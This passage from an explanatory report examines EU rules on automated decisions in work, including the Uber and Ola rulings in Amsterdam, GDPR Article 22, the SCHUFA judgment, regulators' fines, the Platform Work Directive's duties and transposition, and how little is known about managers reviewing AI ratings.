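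Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as unusual patterns in a driver's activity, and alerted the company's risk team. According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of Uber's account, the team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. As described, this is a stricter check than most employers have, and in 2021 the district court accepted it as meaningful human intervention.

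Uber sent the drivers a notice saying that they had committed fraud and could no longer work through the app. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that nobody at Uber contacted them personally or heard their side. Uber said that its employees in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but the appeal court found that it could not show this was much more than a symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. According to the AI Incident Database, Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

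BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court reached a different outcome for one of the four drivers. Where the court found no meaningful human involvement, it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind them so they could check its accuracy. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied and ordered €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day.

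The judgment doesn't prove that the people in Kraków never read the files, since they may have worked carefully and left no trace. But the drivers could not know what happened inside the risk team, so it would have been unreasonable to make them prove that the team did nothing. If evidence existed of what each reviewer opened, what they concluded from it, and how often they rejected a fraud signal, Uber could easily have produced it.

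The second signature added less than it seems to, because two people who see the same signal, follow the same protocol and never hear the driver's side will tend to make the same mistake.

In the Ola case, the drivers wanted to know how the company scored them, and their request covered a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. The court found that several of the two companies' processes met the legal test for automated decisions, including rating drivers, assigning rides, setting prices and calculating the fraud score. Automated decisions at work therefore start well before dismissal. A low rating that brings a driver fewer rides affects her income even if her account stays open.

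### When a person has really decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and so does a suspension that stops someone's income.

A company can't avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who has no influence on the decision. The EU's data-protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator went slightly further in a 2025 draft, arguing that reviewers must also use their authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros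 over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Suppose the picker's team leader sees a score of 82% and clicks "confirm" after ten seconds, and the system sends a warning letter. He may have full authority to refuse, but he has considered only the score. If he instead checks the fault log, listens to the picker, and issues a warning because she had a working spare scanner, the letter might be identical. This review is real even though he agreed with the system, because he looked at evidence that could have changed the result. Regulators therefore can't tell from the outcome of one case whether the review was only a formality.

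Under the same test, the employer in the example vacancy has very probably rejected the 350 applicants below the cut-off through a solely automated decision, because nobody opens their files. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The fact that a person chose the cut-off doesn't change this, because that person never considered any of the applicants.

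Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automatic sifting. The argument is much weaker for 400 applications, which a recruiter could read in 20 hours. Consent is also a poor basis, since applicants and employees can rarely refuse freely. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

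### When the score itself counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

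The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without legal protection. The bank could say that an employee had signed the refusal, and SCHUFA, the only one of the two that knew how the score worked, could say that it hadn't made the decision.

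Many employers also buy scores from outside vendors. If a vendor rates warehouse staff and managers dismiss nearly everyone in the lowest group, the vendor's rating could be a decision under Article 22, even if a manager signs each dismissal letter. The same could be true when a recruiting vendor labels people "do not recommend". The court did not specify how often a company must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The judgment applies less clearly to a company that calculates its own scores, because no third party is involved. In that case, it is enough to ask whether the manager really decided.

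Article 22 may change. PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn the right into a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could decide automatically even if a person could have made the decision. This would give employers more room to do without a reviewer, and it would not make symbolic reviews more substantive.

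### Suspensions with no reviewer

The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if their ratings stayed low. The finding against Uber was based on the complete absence of human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber has ended the practice and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

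The fine complements the 2023 judgment. In the Amsterdam case, drivers challenged permanent dismissals for fraud, and Uber said that people had taken part in those decisions. The regulator looked at decisions made without human involvement, including temporary blocks. A driver earns nothing through the app while her account is blocked, so a person needs to be involved in the first decision, even if the employer regards the suspension as a precaution and somebody will look at the case later.

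The Italian data-protection authority reached a similar conclusion about ratings in 2021, when it fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the food-delivery company Glovo, scored its couriers and gave those with high scores the first choice of working hours. Among other failings, the authority found that the company did not ensure that the results were accurate and fair, and had no proper procedure for couriers to contest a decision or get a person to intervene. A courier with a low score could lose work without anyone deciding to dismiss her, so an employer that reviews only its dismissals would miss such cases.

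### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive turns much of this into specific duties for companies that organise work through apps and websites. Its rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees, and they go further than Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, particularly in what workers can demand.

| Subject | What the platform must do |
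|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account, ending a contract, or anything equally harmful | Have a human being take the decision |
| People who oversee the systems | Give them the competence, training and authority to override, and protect them from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job |
| Evaluation | Examine the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives |
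| Explanation | Name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the decision |
| Written reasons for serious decisions | Give them no later than the day the decision takes effect |
| Reconsideration | Answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or pay compensation |

The rule that a human must decide would achieve little alone, since a company could satisfy its wording by having someone approve every recommendation without reviewing it. The accompanying duties make that harder. A contact person must discuss the facts with the worker, which nobody at Uber did for the drivers in the dismissal case, and written reasons give the worker something to dispute.

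Any overseer may fear that her employer will punish her for overruling its software too often. The directive protects reviewers against this, while the AI Act gives them authority but no comparable protection. Still, a platform can discourage overrides without disciplining anyone. If it expects a reviewer to handle 60 cases an hour, the safest way for her to keep up is to agree with the system. The directive's requirement to provide enough staff for effective oversight could be used to challenge such a quota, though the directive doesn't set a minimum time per case.

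The two-year evaluation can reveal patterns that no individual review can, such as drivers in one district getting lower ratings whatever they do. If it shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. Two years is a long time for software that may change every month, so a careful platform would also evaluate the system after each major update.

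A suspended courier who earns €500 a week could lose €1,000 in the two weeks the platform has to answer her, because the directive leaves the suspension in force during that time. The quality of the initial decision therefore matters more than the right to have it reviewed.

Mistaken suspensions seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, and they don't show how many of the other deactivations were justified. But if even a quarter of suspensions were mistaken, a reviewer who confirmed them all would do serious harm.

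The directive doesn't cover the warehouse picker unless she found the work through a platform. Otherwise, she has to rely on the GDPR, national dismissal law and, from December 2027, the AI Act. Her employer could still adopt the directive's rules, and a works council could ask for them. Written reasons and a named contact person take little effort to provide when the manager already sees the worker every day.

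### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have put parts of the directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten more countries had completed consultations or published plans. The main provisions of the Czech draft act should apply from 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026). France's labour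 minister had said that the country would miss the deadline.

Trade unions also worry about what the late laws will contain. They warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law, according to the EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

A courier in Berlin normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until Germany has passed a law to implement it, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to her without a national law. For now, a platform in most of the EU has to meet the test that Uber failed in Amsterdam, but a courier may have no enforceable right to an answer within two weeks.

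### Little research on managers

There are far fewer experiments on managers who review AI performance ratings than on hiring. Most of what is known about human review of AI in the workplace comes from lawsuits, regulators and surveys, which can show that a company's review failed but not how often ordinary managers accept wrong scores.

The hiring experiments don't fill the gap, because their participants judged strangers from a file and never had to face them. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows much more about them, which should make him rely less on the score. In the European hiring experiment, professionals with firm criteria mostly ignored the tool. But a team leader can't count items picked by 20 people at once, so he may have no independent view of what the system measures. His employer also chose the system and may judge him by its figures.

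Accepting the AI's recommendation can also take more effort in worker evaluation than in hiring. A recruiter who accepts a rejection never hears from the applicant, while a manager who accepts a low score may have to confront a colleague they will see the next morning. Some managers will excuse the low score to avoid that conversation, while others will be glad to say that the computer decided. The hiring research doesn't show which reaction is more common, and it probably depends on how well the manager and worker get on.

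An employer can test whether a productivity score leads its team leaders to overlook errors in the records. It could take 40 anonymous shift records from another site, include some with known errors such as an unrecorded scanner fault, and ask the team leaders what they would do. Half the team leaders would see the productivity score and the other half only the underlying records. If those who saw the score recommended more warnings for shifts with a broken scanner, the score would be leading them to overlook the fault. The test would leave out managers' knowledge of their own staff, so they might do better in real cases, or worse if they dislike the person. To find out, the employer would need a manager from outside the team to review a sample of their actual decisions and speak to the workers concerned.
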